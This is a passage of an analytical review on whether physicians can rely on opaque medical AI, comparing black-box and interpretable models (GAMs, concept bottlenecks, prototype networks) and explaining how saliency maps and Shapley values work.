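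Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a related position, computational reliabilism, in 2021. They hold that a physician can be justified in believing an output because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can inspect that process. They doubt that explanation tools solve the problem of opacity, because physicians would also have to trust the algorithm that explains the first one. They also point out that physicians use MRI scanners, and are responsible for mistakes made with them, without fully understanding how the machines work. Blackman and Veerapen agree with much of this but reject the MRI example because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

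Durán and Jongsma think that even when a diagnosis is reliable, the physician and patient must still choose a course of action in light of medical expertise and the patient's values.

Pierce and colleagues conclude that accuracy is usually enough to justify acting for a current patient. They caution, however, that high accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients but doesn't show when it is wrong about one of them. A system that relies on associations may also fail when circumstances change, for example at a different hospital. They therefore want researchers to keep looking for the causes behind the associations, to benefit future patients.

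They also insist that physicians know what the output refers to. They cite a review of models for predicting acute kidney injury that found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to use the standard international definition, but most of those left out urine output, the criterion that best predicts how patients will fare. A physician who sees "acute kidney injury: 0.70" cannot tell what to do about it, or interpret the model's accuracy figure, without knowing which definition the developers used. The good results of Epic's sepsis model, for example, depended partly on how the company defined sepsis.

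None of these authors shows that a physician can catch a black box's errors without seeing the reasons for its output, and Pierce and colleagues accept that accuracy alone doesn't reveal when the model is wrong about an individual patient. But they don't think physicians must be able to catch every such error before using the model. On their view, a physician who follows a well-tested model and is wrong about one patient in ten serves patients better than one who insists on reasons and is wrong about two in ten.

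### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Critics of the drug comparison argue that although lithium's mechanism is unknown, a physician who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient bear on the choice, and might hesitate if people of the patient's age or ethnicity were rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen, who quote this argument, reply that a physician can make the same check on a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. The physician can do this if the developer has published who those people were. Even then, the physician learns whether the training data included many similar patients, but not which of the patient's characteristics affected the output.

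Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, add that a list of those characteristics might not help, because a network could combine hundreds of variables. Their imagined example includes education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holiday trips to Italy. They also argue that when a physician doesn't understand a new blood test, somebody in medicine usually does, but with a deep network there may be no such expert to ask.

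Another difference is that the mechanism of aspirin stays the same over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data, as Carissa Véliz and colleagues observe in work cited by Pierce and colleagues. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model's weights, but the patients, scanners and record-keeping will still change.

A trial result is only useful to a physician if it applies to their own patients. Drugs can work differently in people unlike those in the trials, but a tablet has the same contents in every hospital. The accuracy of software that reads images also depends on the equipment and the room. An author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. Staff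 could see that failure, but other failures give no such sign. Zech and colleagues found that the same pneumonia network's positive results were far less reliable in Indiana than at Mount Sinai, and staff would not have seen a difference like that in daily use.

Blackman and Veerapen treat this as a problem of testing and training data. An explainable model can also fail at a new hospital, and a wrong answer can come with a reasonable-looking explanation. They are right that explanations do not replace local tests, because only a test can show how much accuracy has fallen. An explanation might help find the cause, for example by showing that a diagnosis depended on the type of X-ray machine.

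The comparison with lithium therefore supports using a black box when someone has recently tested it on similar patients with similar equipment and continues to check its results. A hospital that buys a model based on results from elsewhere has weaker evidence than a physician who prescribes lithium.

### From accurate outputs to healthier patients

A drug trial compares how patients fare with and without the drug, while an accuracy test compares a model's outputs with the correct labels. A model can therefore score well without changing any patient's treatment. In the equivalent of a drug trial, some physicians would have access to the model and others would not, and researchers would compare their patients' outcomes.

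Hatherley and colleagues base their reply to London on this gap. A model's effect on patients depends on how physicians respond to it. In research they cite, people were more likely to reject good advice from an algorithm if they had expertise in the subject, had seen the algorithm make a mistake, or found it opaque. All three could apply to a physician using a deep network. Patients may do better with a slightly less accurate model that physicians understand and use than with an accurate black box that physicians ignore.

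How much accuracy physicians need also depends on what they use a model for. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions that they would examine themselves. One pathologist in the second group said the system "doesn't have to be very accurate".

This reply is a persuasive criticism of London's emphasis on accuracy, but Hatherley and colleagues argue only that patients could fare better with the less accurate model. They do not report a case in which this happened. Physicians may also trust a readable model too much, which would reduce its benefit. Patients may not share the preference for readable models. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in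 other areas.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to a blanket preference for simple models when patients gain nothing that makes up for the lost accuracy, and Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accurate ones. Both positions allow a hospital to choose the less accurate model if a trial shows that patients do better with it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who doubts that physicians usually have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model.

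### The comparison with practice guidelines

Blackman and Veerapen compare a black box to a clinical practice guideline, a published set of recommendations for managing a condition. About half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Physicians use them anyway, weigh them against what they know about the patient, and depart from them when they have good reason. Blackman and Veerapen argue that physicians can treat the output of a black box the same way.

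Physicians can read a guideline, however. If it recommends a drug for adults with a certain infection, the physician can see that its writers did not allow for this patient's failing kidneys. The recommendation states what to do and for whom, even if it lacks evidence. A well-tested deep network provides no such statement to compare with the patient, though there may be good evidence for its accuracy. The comparison with guidelines shows that physicians can responsibly use advice they cannot fully justify, but it is less helpful on how they would know when to depart from a network's advice.

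### Whether a network really offers no grounds

Some defenders of explanation tools agree that physicians need grounds but think deep networks can supply them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) concede in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that post hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but argue that an approximation can still help physicians understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions to others. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which leaves out much of what real gas molecules do but still helps people understand how gases behave. Scientists have validated the gas law, and Holm recognises that explanation tools would have to meet a similar standard for the analogy to hold.

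Even an accurate saliency map shows the physician where to look but not what the network detected there. Holm warns that physicians will tend to fill this gap with whatever they already consider important. If the map highlights the lower part of the 68-year-old's right lung, a physician who suspects heart failure might see fluid there, and a colleague who suspects pneumonia might see infection.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard had raised a related problem in 2023. An explanation describes how someone or something reached a judgement, while a justification gives reasons to think it is right. A list of the features that most influenced a cancer-risk score explains the score, but gives a physician who disagrees with it little reason to accept it, even if every feature looks relevant. MYCIN's printed rules were closer to providing both, because each rule was a step in the program's reasoning and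 also a medical claim that a physician could dispute.

### Decisions that physicians share with patients

A physician might need reasons to give the patient even if a model were never wrong. Bjerring and Busch base a separate argument on this need. They assume that AI will eventually be more accurate than physicians, and that physicians will then have a duty to follow it, other things being equal. They argue that this duty conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which physician and patient share information and deliberate together.

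Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary, for whom a network calculates a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and the physician can only say that the network is very reliable. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts well above hormonal treatment, though Mary would strongly prefer the hormonal treatment. The physician can describe the side effects of each option but cannot explain why the network gives hormonal treatment such a low chance of success. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make a properly informed choice.

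Several authors answer that informed consent has never required an account of mechanisms, only of risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that physicians often have no explanation to give. Some diagnoses are idiopathic, meaning the cause is unknown, and physicians reach others by ruling out the alternatives. They cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have some symptom their physicians cannot explain biologically. Few people think these patients cannot consent to treatment.

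This answers a demand for mechanisms, but Mary wants to know why surgery should suit her better than the treatment she prefers. A physician can often answer that without a mechanism, by describing how similar patients fared with each treatment. Mary's physician cannot, because Bjerring and Busch designed the case so that the network's ranking is the only evidence. They call their examples extreme and accept that many medical systems will be less opaque.

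Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma. If physicians have other medical knowledge to draw on, they can explain their own reasoning to the patient, including the part the black box played. If they have none, they could not judge the model's explanation anyway. The second claim is hasty, because recognising a bad reason can be easier than finding the right answer. A physician with no idea which treatment would suit Mary best could still object if the ranking depended on her hair colour.

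Holm defends a narrower version of Bjerring and Busch's argument. A physician may sometimes be justified in following a model simply because it is well tested, but decisions that the physician and patient share require more. In a choice like Mary's, they need to know, among other things, the model's purpose. If its developers ranked treatments only by the chance of eliminating the cancer, Mary may reasonably care more about other things, and she can do so without knowing anything about the network's weights. Amann and colleagues suggest that, as a minimum for consent, physicians should be able to explain what a system takes as input, what it produces, and how it learned from examples.

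### When overriding a model helps

A physician who questions a model will reject some of its correct answers. Questioning can therefore make its advice less safe, contrary to the assumption behind the argument for seeing reasons. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and the physician overrides it for 15 of them, correcting 6 errors and replacing 9 right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 90 + 6 − 9 = 87 correct decisions, three fewer than if the physician had accepted every output.

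This physician is fairly good at spotting errors. They corrected 6 of the model's 10 errors (60%) and wrongly changed only 9 of its 90 right answers (10%). They still introduced more errors than they corrected, because the model had far more right answers than wrong ones. Tests for rare diseases produce many false alarms for the same reason.

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $d$ the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the physician spoils. Overriding improves accuracy when

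$$(1-a)\,d > a\,f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a model with 90% accuracy, the physician has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The physician in the example is six times as likely. The same skill would help with a weaker model and do more damage with a stronger one:

| Model alone, right per 100 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after overrides |
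|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| 95 | 3 | 9.5 | 88.5 |

This physician breaks even with a model that is right about 86% of the time. An explanation would help with the 90% model if it led the physician to correct more errors, overrule fewer right answers, or both. If the physician still corrected 6 errors, they would have to overrule fewer than 6 right answers to improve on the model alone. An explanation that only made them more suspicious could lead them to correct more errors but also overrule more right answers, and leave patients worse off.

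Some mistakes are worse than others, so these figures do not show that physicians should defer to every accurate model. If the 6 corrected errors were missed cases of heart failure and the 9 right answers that were spoiled each led only to an unnecessary scan, the overrides were probably worthwhile. With these numbers, overriding is worthwhile if correcting an error does more than one and a half times as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm. Physicians can also respond to a disagreement by ordering another test before they choose, which takes time and money but need not spoil a right answer.

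Refusing to use the model can also lead to more errors. If the same physician working alone would be right about 80 of the 100 patients, then using the model is still better, because even with clumsy overrides the physician is right about 87.

The calculation also depends on how accurate the model is at the physician's own hospital. If a model is right 90% of the time where its developers tested it but 80% of the time at a new hospital, the same habit of overriding it harms patients at the first site and helps them at the second. Physicians cannot tell from the outputs alone which situation they are in, but their hospital could find out by recording each override and comparing it with the patient's final diagnosis.

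## Whether accuracy has to be traded for transparency

The case for relying on tested accuracy is strongest when the model physicians can read is less accurate than the black box. Many engineers assume this is usually true. The best-known reason to doubt it is a study of pneumonia patients in which the readable model did at least as well as the others and revealed a dangerous pattern in the data.

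### Why pneumonia patients with asthma seemed safer

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, the forerunners of today's deep networks, were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients.

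Researchers decided against using a neural network to assess pneumonia patients because of a rule learned by a less accurate method. The rule stated that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than average. Without hospital care, their risk was much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept their death rate low.

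The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

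### One curve per variable

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets with a *generalized additive model* (GAM). Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so its contribution rises or falls in a straight line. A GAM gives each variable a curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{46}(x_{46})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f$ is the curve for one of the 46 variables. The age curve, for example, is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90 and then levels off. An extended version, the GA²M, adds terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of variables that interact, such as age and cancer. A physician can view each pair as a coloured grid.

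The calculation for one patient is simple addition. The baseline is about -2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and very low diastolic blood pressure can add 1.0. If no other terms contribute, the total is -0.85, a risk of 30%. If a history of asthma contributed -0.4 (an invented figure), the risk would fall to 22%, and the physician would see which term had lowered it.

A physician can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to protect patients, possibly because they too led to earlier or more aggressive care. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that all heart rates between 40 and 120 had been recorded as zero,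 meaning normal.

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
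| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which puts them close to the GA²M. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana described the GA²M as equal to the best of those networks.

These scores do not reflect the danger of the asthma pattern. Asthmatics in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so a model that rated them as low risk was usually right. Correcting the asthma term could slightly lower the AUROC while making the model safer.

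Physicians still need to know how the hospital treats its patients to interpret a readable model. The asthma curve shows that risk falls, but not that the patients with asthma received intensive care, which explains why. A readable model can also be too large for anyone to check in full. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, although Caruana and colleagues found that fewer than 100 usually mattered for any one patient.

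### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read how they reach each output, rather than black boxes that are explained afterwards. Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

Part of the argument is statistical. A dataset is finite and noisy, so many different models usually fit it almost equally well. Researchers call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

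$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

$F$ is the collection of models being considered, $L$ measures a model's error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error the user will accept. If the set of models with acceptable error is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that a person can read. The pneumonia results are consistent with this, since five quite different methods came within 0.015 of one another.

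This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but one may not exist. Whether it does depends largely on the inputs. A physician can understand a sum of the effects of age and blood pressure because both inputs are already meaningful. But the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, and a model with one curve for each of an X-ray's 262,144 pixels would be unreadable and probably inaccurate.

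Models that perform almost equally well overall can also disagree about individual patients. Two networks with the same AUROC might give the 68-year-old probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 for pneumonia, so the hospital's choice between them could change this patient's treatment.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin wrote with David Carlson, goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also states that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. Developers who have not tried cannot know how much accuracy they would lose.

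### Tables of clinical variables

For data such as ages, diagnoses and laboratory results, most comparisons support Rudin. In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. In the comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning performed better only where the study methods were weak, such as where researchers might have tuned a model on the patients they later tested it on. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites this review and another of breast cancer survival models, which found that machine learning brought negligible improvement.

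Newer results are similar. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do poorly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine learning and deep learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the means do not show which method is better. The wider range for the machine learning and deep learning models probably reflects small samples, which can produce very high scores as well as very low ones.

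Comparing models on the same patients is more informative. *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making* compares models for predicting this cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes in adults taking HIV medication. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC of the main models, though random forests came close.

Transparent models are sometimes less accurate. The 1990s gap of 0.86 to 0.77 is large, and logistic regression trailed LogitBoost by 0.03 on the readmission data. But the GA²M almost completely closed the readmission gap while keeping a separate graph for every term. Logistic regression lost accuracy there because it fits straight lines, and a hospital can avoid that limitation without using a black box. Epic's second sepsis model, built from decision trees, also beat its first, a logistic regression, but the two differed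 in other ways besides model type.

### Images that pass through named findings

With images, the designer has to create the meaningful variables. A *concept bottleneck model* does this by making the network label the features it detects before it gives a diagnosis. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, built several for lung nodules, small round spots on a CT scan that may be cancer.

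1. Radiologists rate each nodule in the training data for features they already use, such as spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge), lobulation and texture.
2. A network learns to predict six of these ratings, the concepts, from the image.
3. A logistic regression calculates the probability of cancer from the six predicted ratings and nothing else.
4. A physician who disagrees with a rating can overwrite it, and the program recalculates the probability.

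The first stage is still a deep network, and nobody can follow how it arrived at a high score for spiculation. But the physician can look at the scan and see whether the nodule has spikes.

Parveen and Zia trained three types of network on the same 764 nodules, each with and without the bottleneck. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, a vision transformer compares patches of the image with one another, and Mamba processes the patches in sequence.

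| Network | AUROC without bottleneck | AUROC with bottleneck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (sliding grids) | 0.9079 | 0.8454 | 0.0625 |
| Mamba | 0.8692 | 0.8428 | 0.0264 |
| Vision transformer | 0.8760 | 0.8725 | 0.0035 |

The vision transformer lost almost no accuracy, but it started out less accurate than the convolutional network. A hospital would want to compare the best black-box model with the best bottleneck model, which differ by about 0.035. The true gap could be larger, because Parveen and Zia counted a nodule as malignant if radiologists had rated it so on average, without requiring a biopsy. Six ratings from the same radiologists may be better at predicting their opinion of malignancy than at predicting cancer.

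The named findings were only moderately accurate. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.51 for the convolutional network and the vision transformer, and 0.41 for Mamba. Corrections helped on average, and in a modified Mamba model, replacing five of the six predictions with the radiologists' ratings raised the AUROC from about 0.84 to 0.89. But accuracy rose steadily with each correction in only 7 of 15 runs, and in one group of patients the model did better with its own ratings than with the radiologists'.

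One possible cause is *leakage*. The number labelled "spiculation" can also carry other information about the nodule, which the final stage learns to use. A radiologist who replaces that number with a rating of the spikes alone removes the other information. Parveen and Zia could not tell whether leakage or an unusual set of ratings was responsible. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a related difficulty, in which corrections do not consistently improve performance on images unlike those in the training data.

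### Images compared with stored examples

Prototype models need no ratings from radiologists. The network divides an image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. During training, it learns prototypes, each a list typical of some recurring detail, such as one kind of border on a mole. For a new image, it measures how closely the patches match each prototype, then scores each diagnosis by multiplying the matches by that diagnosis's weights and adding up the results. The physician can see a patch of the patient's image beside the training example it resembled. But the network may have matched the two for their brightness while the physician compares their shape.

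*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) tested such models on five medical tasks, three of which appear below. Most of the models used a general-purpose vision network with its weights fixed. The "unreadable final stage" is a standard way to turn that network's output into a diagnosis. The skin and bone marrow columns give balanced accuracy, which is the percentage correct in each class, averaged across classes. The X-ray column gives AUROC multiplied by 100.

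| Model | Skin lesions | Bone marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable final stage | 76.4 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| PIP-Net (prototypes) | 69.6 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| PNP (prototypes) | 73.8 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| ProtoViT (prototypes, whole network retrained) | 76.6 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| DDxBasis (learned concepts) | 86.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Best published specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

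Across the five tasks, PIP-Net and PNP scored below the unreadable final stage in 8 of 10 results. PNP's poor result on X-rays may be partly due to changes Huang and colleagues made so it could report several diseases at once.

Their own model, DDxBasis, lost much less accuracy. It learns 144 concepts without labels and groups them into four to six scales, whose contributions add up exactly to the final score, much as the curves in a GAM do. It matched the best specialised models on skin lesions and trailed them by 1.0 to 3.1 points on chest X-rays. Some of those models had trained on more X-rays or used sharper images, so the gap is not entirely due to DDxBasis being readable.

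DDxBasis is also less readable than a list of findings chosen by radiologists. A second AI model names its scales afterwards, some scales fit no known clinical term, and clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports another concept model that matches or beats the black box it learned from on six image collections. Only one of the six, a set of skin lesions, is medical, and the black box was weak on it.

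The scales did help to find shortcuts. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in a training set and on 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dot onto other lesions in the test images, accuracy was 58.1%. One scale carried most of the dot's influence, and deleting it raised accuracy to 78.0%, a repair much like removing the asthma term. In the chest X-rays they found a shortcut that nobody had planted, the direction from which the technician took the image. Bedside X-rays use a different direction from standard ones and tend to show sicker patients. The AUROC was 0.88 when this clue agreed with the usual diagnosis and 0.66 when it conflicted. They did not repair this shortcut.

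### What refusing black boxes may cost

All of these models answer a fixed question from fixed inputs. Diagnosis often starts with a vague complaint, and the physician must decide what to ask and which tests to order. Language models, which are black boxes, can now make these decisions. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for one such system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47%.

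MAI-DxO assigns five roles to one language model. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks the work. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news feature by 字母榜, describes a patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The language model GPT-5, used without these roles, pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The exchange between the roles is readable, but that does not make the underlying language model interpretable.

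If a hospital refused all systems of this kind, the alternative would often be a physician working alone. That would mean 64 wrong diagnoses instead of 17 in 100 hard cases like these, and 53 instead of 20 in 100 emergency cases. These differences are much larger than any AUROC gap between interpretable and black-box models in the studies above. However, they don't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing an interpretable model, because the study compared a black box only with physicians.

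The choice of physicians also matters. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the study did not include the specialists who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The conditions are fairer than in an earlier version of the test in 2025. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians then had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult and got only 19.9% right.

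Simulated cases leave out much of a physician's work. Someone has already examined the patient and written down the findings, so neither the program nor the physician has to detect a faint heart murmur or calm a confused patient enough to get a history. No patient gets worse while waiting for a test result. The journal also picks unusual cases with a definite answer, whereas many patients in a clinic have nothing serious, and a system that looks for rare diseases could send them for needless tests. The emergency cases are more ordinary and come from real patients' records, but those records are also already complete. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients.

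Another study suggests a smaller advantage in emergency care. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Neither study shows how accurate physicians would be with the system's advice.

### How a hospital could measure the trade-off

A hospital needs its own figures on how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model, but for predictions from vital signs and laboratory results it should expect the loss to be small, and it can reasonably ask the seller of a black box to prove otherwise. For scans, the loss varies with the model's design, from almost nothing to 0.06 or more in AUROC. For open-ended diagnosis, there may be no interpretable model worth comparing.

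Parveen and Zia's approach of testing both kinds of model on the same patients would suit a hospital well. The hospital would run the best available black box and the best interpretable model it can build or buy on recent patients whose data was not used to train either. It would set the two thresholds to give the same number of false alarms, then count the cases each model missed.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the black box catches 40 of them while the interpretable model catches 38. Both models catch the same 35 patients, the black box alone catches 5 more, and the interpretable model alone catches 3. A split of 5 to 3 could easily be chance, as eight coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 73% of the time. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 30, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The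 hospital could then be fairly confident that the interpretable model misses about two more cases per 1,000 patients, and decide whether being able to read and correct the model is worth missing them.

The count can still favour the wrong model if past treatment has distorted the records, as it did for patients with asthma. Clinicians should therefore read the interpretable model's curves before the test, correct any that look dangerous, and score the model before and after the corrections. They should also review the charts of patients on whom the two models disagree, because some of the extra cases the black box catches may be patients whom a physician had already started treating for sepsis.

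## What explanation tools compute, and whether they can be believed

A hospital that chooses a black-box model can still attach a post hoc explanation to each output. The common methods colour parts of an image, divide a risk score among the patient's measurements, or show how the patient would have to differ for the output to change. None of these methods fully explains why a patient got, for example, a high score for pneumonia, but a physician can easily mistake the result for a full explanation.

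### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described an early saliency map for deep networks. Their method takes a trained network, one image and one diagnosis $c$. For every pixel, it calculates how fast the score $S_c$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

$I_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and the vertical bars discard the sign. The physician sees scattered bright dots, each marking a pixel where a small change in brightness would raise or lower the score a lot. A dot may therefore lie on something that lowered the score.

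*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that produces smooth patches of colour. The method uses the last set of grids that the network calculates from the image. Each grid records where a complicated pattern appears.

1. For each grid $A^k$, the program calculates how much the score $y^c$ would change if each cell's value rose slightly. The average over all $Z$ cells is the grid's weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
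2. It multiplies every grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
3. It sets negative totals to zero (a step called ReLU), stretches the result over the image and colours it, often with red for the highest values.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and -0.2 for pneumonia. A cell with values of 3 and 1 gets 1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3 and turns red. A cell with values of 1 and 4 gets 0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3, which becomes zero. On the finished map, a region that counted against pneumonia therefore looks the same as one that made no difference.

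The map is also coarse. When a DenseNet-121 processes a 512 by 512 pixel X-ray, its last grids have 16 by 16 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth edges of a red patch come from stretching the map to the size of the X-ray and do not trace anything in the lung.

### Shapley values

Many tools use Shapley values to explain predictions based on measurements such as age and blood results. Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the patient's measurements, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average prediction.

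Suppose a sepsis model uses only age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| What the model knows about the patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.15 |
| Lactate | 0.30 |
| Age and lactate | 0.45 |

The method reveals the measurements one at a time, in every possible order. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk by 0.20, and age then adds 0.15. If age comes first, it adds 0.05, and lactate then adds 0.30. Lactate's average contribution is (0.20 + 0.30)/2 = 0.25, and age's is (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.35, from 0.10 to 0.45. The physician usually sees these averages as two bars, with the longer one for lactate.

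For a model $f$ with a set $F$ of features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs through every set of the other features and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the contributions add up to the output. With the 326 record features of the Michigan network, the sum would have about $10^{98}$ terms, so in practice software estimates it from a sample.

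The bars don't show how the measurements interact. In the example, age adds 0.05 alone but 0.15 when the model also has the lactate value. The method splits the extra 0.10 equally between age and lactate, so the physician cannot tell from the bars that age mattered mainly because the lactate was high. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version of the method that lists pairs of features separately. Clinicians at a Shanghai hospital can open a list of the ten most important items behind each suggested insulin dose.

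Most models cannot make a prediction when an input such as lactate is missing. To simulate not knowing the lactate, explanation software fills in values from other patients and averages the model's predictions. A common simplification treats the features as independent, which can combine one patient's blood pressure with another's lactate and create patients who could not exist. The model's predictions for these patients then affect the explanation for the real patient.

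The explanation also depends on the choice of comparison patients. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula calculates each input's contribution as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the comparison patients' average. If each year of age adds 0.02 to the score, a 68-year-old's age contributes +0.36 when the average age is 50 and -0.14 when it is 75. For the same patient and model, age is shown as raising the score in the first case and lowering it in the second.

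### What a contribution of 0.25 does not mean

Most importantly, lactate's Shapley value does not mean that lactate caused a quarter-point rise in the patient's risk of sepsis, or that lowering it would remove that risk. Lactate is partly a sign of how ill the patient is. A treatment that cleared it from the blood without treating the infection would lower the model's output, but the patient would still have sepsis. Similarly, Shapley values for the pneumonia networks of the 1990s would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, which would have described the networks correctly but been dangerous as medical advice.

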